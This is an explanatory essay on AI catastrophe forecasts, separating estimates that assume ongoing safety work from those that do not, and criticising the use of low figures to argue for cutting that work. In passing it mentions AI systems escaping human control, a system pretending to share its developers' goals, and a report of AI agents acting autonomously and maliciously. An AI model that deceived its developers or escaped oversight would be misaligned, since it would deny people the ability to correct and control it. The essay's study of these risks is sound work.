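# Low AI catastrophe forecasts that assume safety work, and their use as reasons to cut it

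## Conditional and unconditional forecasts of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe is the probability that a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, a pandemic or a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, will happen by some date. People can often act beforehand to reduce the danger, so a forecaster has to decide whether to take those actions into account.

Take an asteroid on a collision course with Earth. Left alone, it hits. But suppose a space agency has a spacecraft ready to push it off course, and everyone who understands the programme expects the push to work. A forecaster who wants to be accurate will then put the chance of an impact close to zero. It would be a bad mistake to conclude that the agency can scrap the spacecraft, since the spacecraft is the reason the chance is close to zero. The point comes from a reader's comment under an essay by two Princeton computer scientists,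 Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential.)

### The terms, on one asteroid

Mitigation means any effort that lowers the chance or size of a catastrophe. Here it is the deflection programme. For AI it covers safety research, regulation, monitoring and developers' own safeguards. A policy path is a stated course of mitigation over the forecast period. For example, the agency might add a second spacecraft, keep the one it has, or cancel the programme.

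A conditional forecast gives the probability of the event if a stated condition holds, for instance that the agency follows one of those paths. Suppose the engineers give their spacecraft a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing (all numbers in this example are invented). If the agency keeps the programme, the chance of impact is 0.1%, which is the residual risk, the risk that remains with mitigation in place. If the agency cancels the programme, the chance is 100%, because nothing else would stop the asteroid. This is the no-mitigation risk, the risk there would be if the mitigation in question were absent.

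An unconditional forecast is the probability that the event happens, averaged over everything the forecaster thinks people may do about it. The averaging is literal. Suppose the forecaster sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that the legislature cancels the programme before launch. Then, reading the vertical bar as "given that":

P(impact) = P(kept) × P(impact | kept) + P(cancelled) × P(impact | cancelled)

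= 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.002

So the unconditional forecast is about 0.2%, half of it from the engineering and half from the politics. "Unconditional" is a slightly misleading word, because the figure depends on many conditions, which the forecaster has weighted and combined into one number.

The figures 0.1%, 0.2% and 100% are all correct for the same asteroid, and a newspaper could print any of them as "the risk of impact".

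### Three questions behind one AI number

People rarely confuse conditional and unconditional forecasts of asteroid impacts, because an asteroid is a purely physical system and the published odds normally leave out human action. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and that data from nuclear weapons tests, plus some assumptions from physics, give the size of impact that would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and collapse agriculture. When the odds that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about 3% in February 2025, astronomers based that figure on its orbit and didn't have to guess what a legislature would do.

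AI has no such default. Leave out all human action and the risk vanishes, as the commenter under the essay noticed, because people have to build the AI in the first place. A forecaster must therefore keep the building in and make some choice about the rest: the safety teams, the laws, the public alarm after a bad accident. Depending on that choice, "the probability of AI catastrophe" can answer at least three questions:

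- What will happen, given every response the forecaster expects from governments, developers and the public?
- What will happen if safety effort stays as it is today?
- What will happen if governments or developers cut that effort?

A forecast that accounts for every response the forecaster expects is unconditional. The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately gave unconditional estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). Answering the other two questions requires conditional forecasts, each assuming a different policy path.

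An unconditional forecast of catastrophe can be much higher or lower than one that assumes safety effort stays at today's level. Someone who expects governments to regulate AI more strictly as it grows more capable will give a lower unconditional forecast. Someone who expects a race in which developers drop precautions to keep up will give a higher one. These two people could agree completely about the technology and the effects of each policy, and still give different unconditional forecasts because they disagree about what governments and developers will do.

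The commenter went much further and concluded that the whole probabilistic approach is useless, because they saw no well-defined baseline for AI without mitigation. With climate change, one can at least describe a world in which nobody has any incentive to cut emissions. The commenter said that AI forecasters try to imagine capabilities rising while safety does not improve, and called this hopelessly unrealistic because companies make their systems controllable and reliable as an ordinary part of making a product.

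The premise seems right, but the conclusion seems too strong. A developer that did nothing to make its AI follow instructions would have little to sell, so "the risk with no mitigation" may well have no clear meaning. But hardly anyone proposes to abolish all mitigation. Real proposals concern a research budget, a testing requirement or a particular team, and one can ask what the risk would be with and without it. This is why the definition of no-mitigation risk above refers to the mitigation *in question*. Whether anyone can estimate those two risks reliably is a separate and difficult question.

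### What "P(doom)" leaves open

Most people know these forecasts as P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term goes back to about 2009 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached the general public in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

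Hubinger's statement is more specific than most because it gives an outcome and a deadline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to demand both of forecasters after noticing that expert predictions tend to be vague and that people seldom hold the experts to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) illustrates the complaint with a pundit who announces that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, without defining "crisis" or "soon".

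Forecasts of "doom" can refer to different events over different periods. Axios uses the word for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control. An AI that escaped control could take power without killing everyone, and a forecaster may give those two events quite different odds. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that speakers can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years or within 80 to 200 years. Others may mean the chance that humanity dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) or superintelligence (AI that far surpasses them). Those last two forecasts assume that the technology arrives, so a person who doubts it ever will can give a high number for them and a low number overall.

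Recent figures differ on all of this. The table below includes figures from superforecasters, who are people chosen for their excellent records on short-range forecasting questions. A group of them took part in a tournament on existential risks in late 2022. The table also includes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting.

| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
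|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, reported by Axios | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade of September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, reported by Axios | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, reported by Axios | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, reported by Harford | under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2050 |
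| Superforecasters (median), reported by Narayanan and Kapoor | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | 2100 |

Deadlines also change as people repeat the forecasts. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates the forecast as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

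None of the five figures, as reported, comes with a statement of the policies it assumes, and a reader usually can't infer them from the number. A person who gives a 1% chance of AI catastrophe may think the technology is harmless, or that it is dangerous but will be well controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that these are subjective probabilities, which forecasters can give without showing any method, and that the written rationales from the 2022 tournament contain mostly speculation rather than quantitative models.

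Some of the people most worried about AI have asked for forecasts of doom to state what they are conditional on. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for two decades. His first objection to the term is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given a particular course of action. In its own commentary, the post suggests distinguishing at least two probabilities, the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the chance of doom all things considered. How hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions.

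A commenter there raised the good objection that developers won't be using present techniques when they build superintelligence, so the present-conditions number could greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected frustrating arguments in which one person quotes that number and another takes it as a forecast of what will actually happen. This mistake is the reverse of the asteroid confusion, because it treats a high conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

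High estimates can also take expected mitigation into account. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, ends with its writer's own estimate of around 80%. The writer attributes most of the remaining 20% to the possibility that the US government will stop anyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Without that possibility, the estimate would be well above 80%.

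The same writer defends the term as a quick way to find out where somebody stands, since a person who answers "below 1%" needs a different conversation from one who answers "80%". That seems fair, because in a conversation the other person can ask which policy path the number assumes. But if someone uses the number to settle a budget, that path needs to be written down.

### Self-undermining use and self-defeating forecasts

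Many estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are low partly because the forecasters expect safety research, regulation and vigilance to continue. Reducing that effort because of such an estimate would remove one of the conditions the estimate depends on.

Some low forecasts don't assume safety work, because the people who give them doubt that AI will ever become capable enough to threaten everyone. An argument against safety spending that cites such a forecast may be wrong, but it doesn't contradict itself. There are also opponents of AI restrictions who don't rely on a low forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because they think forecasts of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and they favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

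*Self-undermining use* here means citing a forecast to support an action that would remove a condition the forecast relied on. An example is a minister who cites the 0.2% figure while moving to cancel the deflection programme. The forecaster has done nothing wrong, since the figure was correct when given. The minister's argument is bad even if the motion fails and the spacecraft launches on time. The argument is worse when the gap between the residual risk and the no-mitigation risk is larger, and for this asteroid the gap is nearly 100 percentage points.

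A *self-defeating forecast* is one whose publication causes behaviour that makes it false. Suppose astronomers publish the 0.2% figure and nobody cites it as a reason for anything, but the public relaxes, the programme's best engineers leave for more urgent work, no one replaces them, and the spacecraft misses. Or suppose the astronomers publish an alarming figure, and a frightened government builds three more spacecraft, which makes the alarm look unwarranted. In both cases the forecast fails because people react to its publication, even if nobody misinterprets the number.

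The two problems can occur together, as when the minister's speech persuades the legislature to cut the programme and the asteroid hits. But they need different remedies. A listener can catch the minister's mistake by asking what the forecaster assumed about the programme. Asking that won't stop a published forecast from changing how people behave, so a forecaster who wants to allow for the change has to predict how the audience will respond as well as whether the asteroid will hit.

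## How expected safety work enters published AI risk estimates

A few forecasters have written down what they expected people to do about AI risk. Others made remarks that let readers infer it, and many have not mentioned it.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He wrote that his figures "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", in a passage that Michael Aird copied into a public database of existential risk estimates in 2020. Ord's estimate for AI isn't low, but it would have been higher if he had expected people to do no more than they were already doing.

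Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, published a long interview in which Ord explained how to read the 1 in 10. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(loss of control | smarter-than-human AI)

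= 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

This calculation has no separate factor for safety work. Most of its effect must be included in the 20%, although a government that delayed AI would lower the 50% too. Ord thought a chance of survival above 80% was hard to defend because the people working on alignment were finding it extremely difficult. His 80% therefore assumes that the problem is hard and that people will work harder on it as the danger becomes clearer.

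Koehler asked Ord why he expected people to make that effort. He answered that as his two largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, came closer, there would be near misses and other signs too strong to ignore. He hoped that people who were already worried would persuade the rest before then. Nearly all of this was still in the future when he gave the figure, and it might not happen.

In the book, Ord wrote only that his estimates would have been "substantially higher" under business as usual, meaning that concern about the risks, and the resources devoted to them, stay at today's level. In the interview he gave a figure only for all existential risks together, about 1 in 3 this century under business as usual, compared with 1 in 6 in the book. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said humanity will probably remove one before pulling the trigger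 and could remove both with a real effort. Aird, working from the book, wasn't sure whether the two bullets were an estimate or a poetic illustration, but Ord called 1 in 3 his best guess in the interview, which seems to settle the question.

Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone, but his other numbers imply a rough range. If the risks are independent, a total of 1 in 6 with 1 in 10 from AI leaves about 7% for everything else. If AI accounted for the whole rise in total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3, AI risk would rise from 10% to about 28%. If every risk roughly doubled, AI risk would rise to about 20%. Neither estimate is Ord's, and the independence assumption is crude.

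Ord left business as usual out of his main estimates for two reasons. He thought figures based on it would mislead readers by overstating the actual chance of a catastrophe, since he didn't believe people would go on ignoring the danger. He also found the condition hard to define, because it could mean that effort stays at the same level or that it keeps growing at the same rate. Koehler suggested that it meant carrying on roughly as now without much more effort, rather than doing nothing, and Ord agreed.

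That exchange matters for anyone who wants to use his numbers in a budget debate. The 1 in 3 includes the safety work that people were already doing in 2020, so it is not a no-mitigation risk. Neither it nor the 1 in 6 estimates the risk if governments or developers cut that work. Ord's choice of an all-things-considered figure seems right for a book about how likely a catastrophe is. But as he pointed out himself, people often take estimates like his to mean the risk if everyone just carries on.

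Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reported that none of his estimates had changed much. On AI, he counted the race between the largest technology companies as bad news and the new interest from governments as good news. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety, and the US and UK had each launched a national safety institute. Ord said his estimates had changed little partly because he usually rounds them to the nearest factor of ten. He had also already allowed for a response to AI risk, so good news of this kind might not lower his AI estimate much unless the response was stronger than he expected.

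In the same talk, Ord distinguishes two developments that lower forecasts of climate risk. Humanity reduced the risk itself by bringing carbon emissions below the business-as-usual path. Scientists also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate reacts to carbon, and learned that extreme warming had been less likely all along. Governments could undo only the first of these, by abandoning their policies. The same distinction matters for a low estimate of AI risk, because the forecaster may be counting on people's efforts or may have learned something reassuring about the technology.

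### What the tournament's forecasters were counting on

The superforecasters gave their 0.38% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in various fields. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, collected written arguments along with the numbers, so the tournament is a good place to look for both kinds of reason. Rose Hadshar described the AI results in a post written with the institute.

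Participants first forecast alone and then, over four stages, argued with teammates and revised their forecasts. Because long-range forecasts can't be scored for decades, the organisers also asked each person to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast on those questions, and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. The median AI expert ended at a 3% chance of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. This was about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other.

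The extinction question had no policy condition attached, but each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these at length.

Some arguments for low numbers depend on mitigation. Forecasters in one team reasoned that because AI safety is a hot topic, the field will keep developing and may produce breakthroughs. Optimists in another thought that regulation would develop if and when AI became a risk, and they expected built-in fail-safes and AI systems that keep other AI systems in check. A third team's summary includes the prediction that "A human will always be kept in the loop". Several forecasters thought that nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons because the danger is obvious. One wrote that they could imagine, "and hope to see", a law against training AI to optimise humans, so their forecast may partly reflect what they wanted.

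Each of these expectations could fail because of someone's decision. Funders can stop paying for alignment research, legislatures can decline to regulate, and militaries can remove humans from decision-making to speed it up. Forecasters on the other side of the argument thought the military scenario was likely.

Other arguments for low numbers don't depend on safety work, so they wouldn't be affected by cutting it. Some forecasters doubted that the methods of 2022 would ever lead to AGI, and noted that AI enthusiasts had missed their own deadlines before. Many thought it would be extraordinarily hard to kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AGI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote villages because, like raccoons, they would pose no threat to it. One participant, quoted in a comment under Hadshar's post, remembered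 a man in the group who believed such a catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world.

A few arguments are harder to classify as assuming safety work. One team expected the armed forces of the US, Russia, China and others to fight an AI that tried to seize factories and supply chains. This is a human response, but it doesn't depend on a safety budget because armies exist for other reasons.

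The people with higher forecasts disputed the mitigation arguments. They thought safety research was falling behind, and one team cited a small piece of evidence for this. In another forecasting competition, forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. Some of the people with higher forecasts also thought effective regulation was impossible.

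The summaries don't show how much weight anyone gave to each argument, and a median combines forecasts made for quite different reasons. So the tournament shows that expected mitigation is part of the case for 0.38%, but not what the figure would have been without it.

The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, and the experts a 12% chance, to a lesser catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An AI could do that without reaching remote villages, so the difficulty of reaching them does little to lower these forecasts. Expected mitigation therefore probably plays a larger part in them than in the extinction forecasts.

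Doubts about the technology also mattered. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median chance by 2200 was 3% under the same assumption. The starting figure is lower than 0.38% because not everyone answered the survey. Hadshar reports no matching question that assumed regulation never comes or safety research stops. Answers to such a question would have shown how much of the low figure depended on mitigation.

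All of these forecasts come from before the release of ChatGPT, and the arguments from slow progress have since weakened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Axios describes further leaps in the year to September 2026, including in how much AI can speed up AI research. Anyone defending a figure like 0.38% today has to rely less on AI being far away and more on the remaining arguments, including mitigation.

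The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, so neither group can point to a better record.

### The sceptics and the worried in 2023

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people to find out why the two camps disagreed so much. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and defended their view well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They spent much of that time debating on a forum and in one-to-one video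 calls.

The study's participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. During the study, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

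Doubts about AI progress can't explain most of this gap. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study instead lists four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond human abilities in everything that matters;
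- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult;
- how well society will respond to the dangers.

The sceptics expected developers and governments to put guardrails in place more or less by default. One of them, given the alias Kim in the study, had become more confident of regulation after ChatGPT and GPT-4 because governments were paying attention. Another said their forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, reasoning that the more people worry about AI, the more seriously they will respond. The worried participants replied that regulation usually comes after an accident, and that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short.

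The study also has figures on how many sceptics were counting on regulation. Participants forecast whether certain AI regulation would happen by 2030, then estimated the chance of catastrophe if it did. All eleven worried participants and six of the eleven sceptics would have lowered their estimates. The other five sceptics would have left theirs unchanged.

A forecaster who would lower an estimate on learning that regulation had arrived must, to be consistent, raise it on learning that regulation would not arrive, because the unconditional forecast is the average of the two, weighted by probability. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster at 25% and an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower the forecast to 6.2%, its failure to happen should raise the forecast to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

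Six of the eleven sceptics' forecasts depended at least slightly on the chance of regulation. The other five sceptics had low forecasts that didn't depend on this regulation, though some may have been counting on later laws or technical work. Seven of the ten sceptics who answered said they would be less worried if researchers found a solution to alignment. These groups are tiny and the counts show only the direction of the change, but they are better evidence than the tournament's team summaries because each answer concerns one person's own forecast.

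Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six cited the public and official reaction to AI that spring as a reason, so their new estimates took expected mitigation into account. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing down dangerous research now seemed more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they said they "did not really include" in their original model.

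In that last case, the 21% estimate was close to a forecast without regulation, though no one could have known this from the number alone, and the 18% estimate included the effect of some regulation. The participant hadn't learned anything reassuring about AI itself. If the expected laws never came, the participant would have to raise the estimate again to be consistent.

Some low forecasts, though, depend only loosely on safety work, if at all. In one call, a sceptic with the alias Blake, who put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, said that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and suspected that future ones would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley, the worried participant on the call, couldn't see how anyone with those views could arrive at 1 in 1,000. The moderator wondered whether Blake was allowing for countless developments that nobody had thought of, and Blake thought that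 might be fair.

In Wesley's own view, humanity would be fine if researchers solved two problems, and had roughly even odds if they didn't. The first is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, and the second is how to prevent a system from pretending to share its developers' goals. So on this view, nearly all the risk depended on whether safety research succeeded.

As in the tournament, the choice of outcome made a large difference. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, about eight times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or wellbeing, the groups came closer still, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried participants. Quoting 0.12% as the sceptics' view of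 AI risk leaves out most of what they were worried about.

### Estimates with the condition attached

Very few estimates are explicitly conditional on policy. Aird's database has separate sheets for conditional and unconditional estimates, and in May 2020 its conditional sheet had four entries on existential risk from AI. Three were conditional on something about the technology, such as human-level AI arriving, and only one on something about mitigation. In the May 2023 version, Aird still warned that it is often hard to tell what an estimate is conditional on.

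In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave roughly a 10% chance that AI systems working against humans would cause an existential catastrophe if longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) did no additional work to prevent it. With the work he expected from them, his estimate was about 5%. In 2020 he seems to have raised these estimates to about 15% and 9%, because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI capabilities jump suddenly. So he expected longtermists' work to remove about half of this risk by his 2019 estimates, and about two fifths by his 2020 estimates.

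The higher number in each pair still assumes a lot of mitigation. Shah expected longtermists to be one of many groups arguing for caution over a decision as important as building powerful AI. His pair therefore shows the effect of longtermists' work alone, and can't be used to estimate the risk if companies and governments also stopped trying to reduce it.

Shah called the numbers made up, and Aird pieced them together from online comments that Shah may not have meant literally. The condition is also a little unclear, because it could mean no *additional* work by longtermists or no work by them at all. But even a rough pair of estimates like this can help a funder judge how much that work would reduce the risk, which neither number could do alone.

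Another of Shah's guesses in Aird's database helps to show how much of his optimism depended on safety work. In 2020 he gave about a 30% chance that the first thing developers try just works, so that nobody needs to solve an alignment problem. If the chance of catastrophe is 9%, about 60% remains for futures in which there is something to solve and humanity still avoids this kind of catastrophe. Some of that 60% must come from luck or from the technology not arriving, and the rest comes from safety work.

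Paul Christiano's warning about superintelligence is explicitly about one policy path, in which developers build it before alignment has improved enough. Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and in September 2026 he joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that week that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", in which case most people could die. Axios, which quotes him, reports no probability for the whole chain of events.

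A person could agree with all of this and still give a low overall forecast, because they expect alignment to improve in time or expect that nobody will build superintelligence without it. In 2019 Christiano gave a fairly moderate estimate himself, guessing that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by around 10%, and added that he would give different numbers if asked again. He may have become more worried since, but the two statements don't show it, because he didn't state in the warning how likely its condition is.

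Evan Hubinger's forecast from the same month, by comparison, was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Axios reports that he also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That statement describes the present, so it doesn't show whether his figure allows for someone finding a plan during the decade. The figure could mean something very different depending on whether it does.

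The table sorts the estimates by how clearly a reader can tell what policy they assume. "Stated" means the forecaster named the assumption, "implied" means it appears among the reasons some of the forecasters gave, and "absent" means the published account of the figure doesn't show what was assumed.

| Estimate | Made in | Outcome | Deadline | Policy assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10%, recorded by Aird | 2020 | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | stated: people respond to the growing risk with substantial efforts |
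| Ord, about 1 in 3, reported by Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | existential catastrophe from any cause | this century | stated: concern and resources stay at the 2020 level |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38%, reported by Hadshar | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | implied: some expected regulation, more safety research and human control of weapons |
| Tournament AI experts, 3%, reported by Hadshar | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | implied: the team summaries mix experts' and superforecasters' reasons |
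| Sceptics, 0.12%, reported by Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | implied: six of eleven would have lowered their forecasts given regulation |
| Worried participants, 20%, reported by Rosenberg and colleagues | 2023 | extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | implied: three lowered their forecasts because of the public and official response |
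| Shah, about 15%, recorded by Aird | 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | none given | stated: longtermists do no additional work |
| Shah, about 9%, recorded by Aird | 2020 | existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | none given | stated: longtermists do the work he expected of them |
| Christiano, "I expect", reported by Axios | 2026 | permanent loss of control over superintelligence | none given | stated: developers build it without more robust alignment |
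| Hubinger, over 10%, reported by Axios | 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | absent |

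## How the assumption is lost and the low figure is used against safety measures

### What people leave out when they repeat a forecast

Toby Ord wrote in his book that his 10% estimate allows for people responding to the danger from AI, but someone who sees the number elsewhere may never learn this. Hadshar put it in a table next to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Notes in the table caution that Ord's estimate covers more outcomes than extinction and runs to 2120 rather than 2100, but they don't mention that it allows for people responding to the danger.

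The extinction section of the same table lists AI figures from several other people and groups, from 0.0005% to 5.8%, with notes on the outcome each figure refers to. The note on a figure from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, also states the assumption that the probability of AGI rises steadily between 2043 and 2100, but none of the notes mentions regulation or safety research. Similarly, Hadshar's opening summary covers how much the superforecasters' figure depends on AGI arriving, but the forecasters' hopes for regulation and safety research appear much further down, with the details in footnotes.

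The omission does little harm in the table, because Ord and the tournament's forecasters all gave unconditional estimates. But part of the gap between 10% and 0.38% could come from different expectations of what governments and developers will do, and a reader relying on the notes would look for the explanation only in definitions and dates.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize the tournament much more briefly in the introduction to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, writing that its forecasters estimated "roughly a 3% chance" of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median of the 29 AI experts alone. The sentence leaves out the 88 superforecasters' 0.38%, the tournament's definition of extinction, and everything the forecasters expected people to do.

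Saeri and colleagues mention the tournament in passing, as an example of a risk that looks grave but unlikely. They weren't arguing against safety measures, and they understood the problem well enough to specify the level of mitigation in their own survey questions. A one-sentence summary of someone else's work has little room for its assumptions, so writers probably don't need a motive to leave them out.

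Lists of forecasts have even less room for the assumptions behind each number. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks the estimates of well-known people alongside familiar dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of powerful AI, warns readers that definitions differ and that the estimates often lack deadlines, but not that assumptions about policy differ too.

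One entry does include such an assumption. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is listed at 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Readers can therefore see that his estimate would be much higher if a pause were impossible. The superforecasters' entry has no comparable note, and the entry for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who worked at Meta, has only "less likely than an asteroid".

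A call for mitigation can also be turned into a low estimate. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* is a web page whose editors grade public figures' remarks from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". Their evidence for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability, but the editors put Altman under "very unlikely". They mark the grade as their own estimate.

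### The arguments opponents of safety measures use

The table shows what six public figures with low or supposedly low estimates said about the risk and about safety measures. All the remarks come from the same collection.

| Speaker | Date | Remark about the risk | Number given | Remark about safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | June 2023 | AI has no goals and isn't alive | none | there should be no regulatory barriers to open-source AI |
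| Margrethe Vestager, then EU competition commissioner | June 2023 | extinction is possible but unlikely, and discrimination is the larger concern | none | none |
| Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | July and October 2023 | existential risk is a distraction from practical issues | none | the world should take the UN's climate science panel as a model |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | October 2023 and January 2024 | AI is less likely than most other things to cause extinction | none | regulation out of fear of superhuman AI is premature |
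| Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission | November 2023 | she wants to stay an optimist | about 15% | none |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | January and April 2024 | nothing in development for the coming year comes close to an existential risk | none | Meta should release general intelligence openly, but responsibly |

Only Khan gives a number, 15%, and she doesn't use it to argue against anything. It also isn't low by most people's standards. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, and they report that experts were bewildered to hear Khan call it optimistic.

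Andreessen's argument doesn't assume that safety work will be done. He says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and if that's true, it's true whether or not anyone funds safety research. He may be wrong, though, since a system might pursue an objective without being alive.

Zuckerberg's remark is about the lack of danger from particular systems over one year, which ended in April 2025. Anyone who repeats it today as a general view of AI risk leaves out that time limit. More recently, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites this finding, then adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Evidence about current systems can support decisions about those systems, but a forecast to 2100 has to cover systems that nobody has built yet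 and what people will do about them.

Suleyman and Vestager show that a person can dismiss extinction risk and still want governments to act. Suleyman called existential risk a "completely bonkers distraction", and three months later he wanted an international scientific body. Vestager was more worried about discrimination, which could be a reason for different rules rather than fewer.

LeCun and Andreessen were mainly resisting new regulation, rather than asking governments to end an existing safety programme. Resisting new regulation can still undermine a low forecast if the forecast assumes that the regulation will be adopted. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe partly because they expect a law that requires testing of AI models. A lobbyist who quoted the 0.1% to defeat that law would be removing something the figure partly depended on, even though no existing rule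 had changed. The lobbyist could avoid this problem by quoting a business-as-usual forecast, provided it assumed no new rules.

None of the six people quotes a figure like 0.38% as a reason to cut safety work. But this is a small sample, drawn from interviews, essays and social media posts, so it is unclear how often witnesses and lobbyists use such figures in hearings, or in debates over state AI laws and federal pre-emption (national rules that override state ones).

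High figures have reached politicians. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that advocates were using high estimates to justify restrictive policies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% spread online. The same week, Axios reported that US senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers.

### LeCun's "agency"

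LeCun based his low estimate on what people will do. On 31 October 2023 he wrote on X that the risk was "considerably less than most other potential causes of human extinction", and added, "Because we have agency in this." He was in a public dispute that autumn with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had also won the Turing Award for their work on AI.

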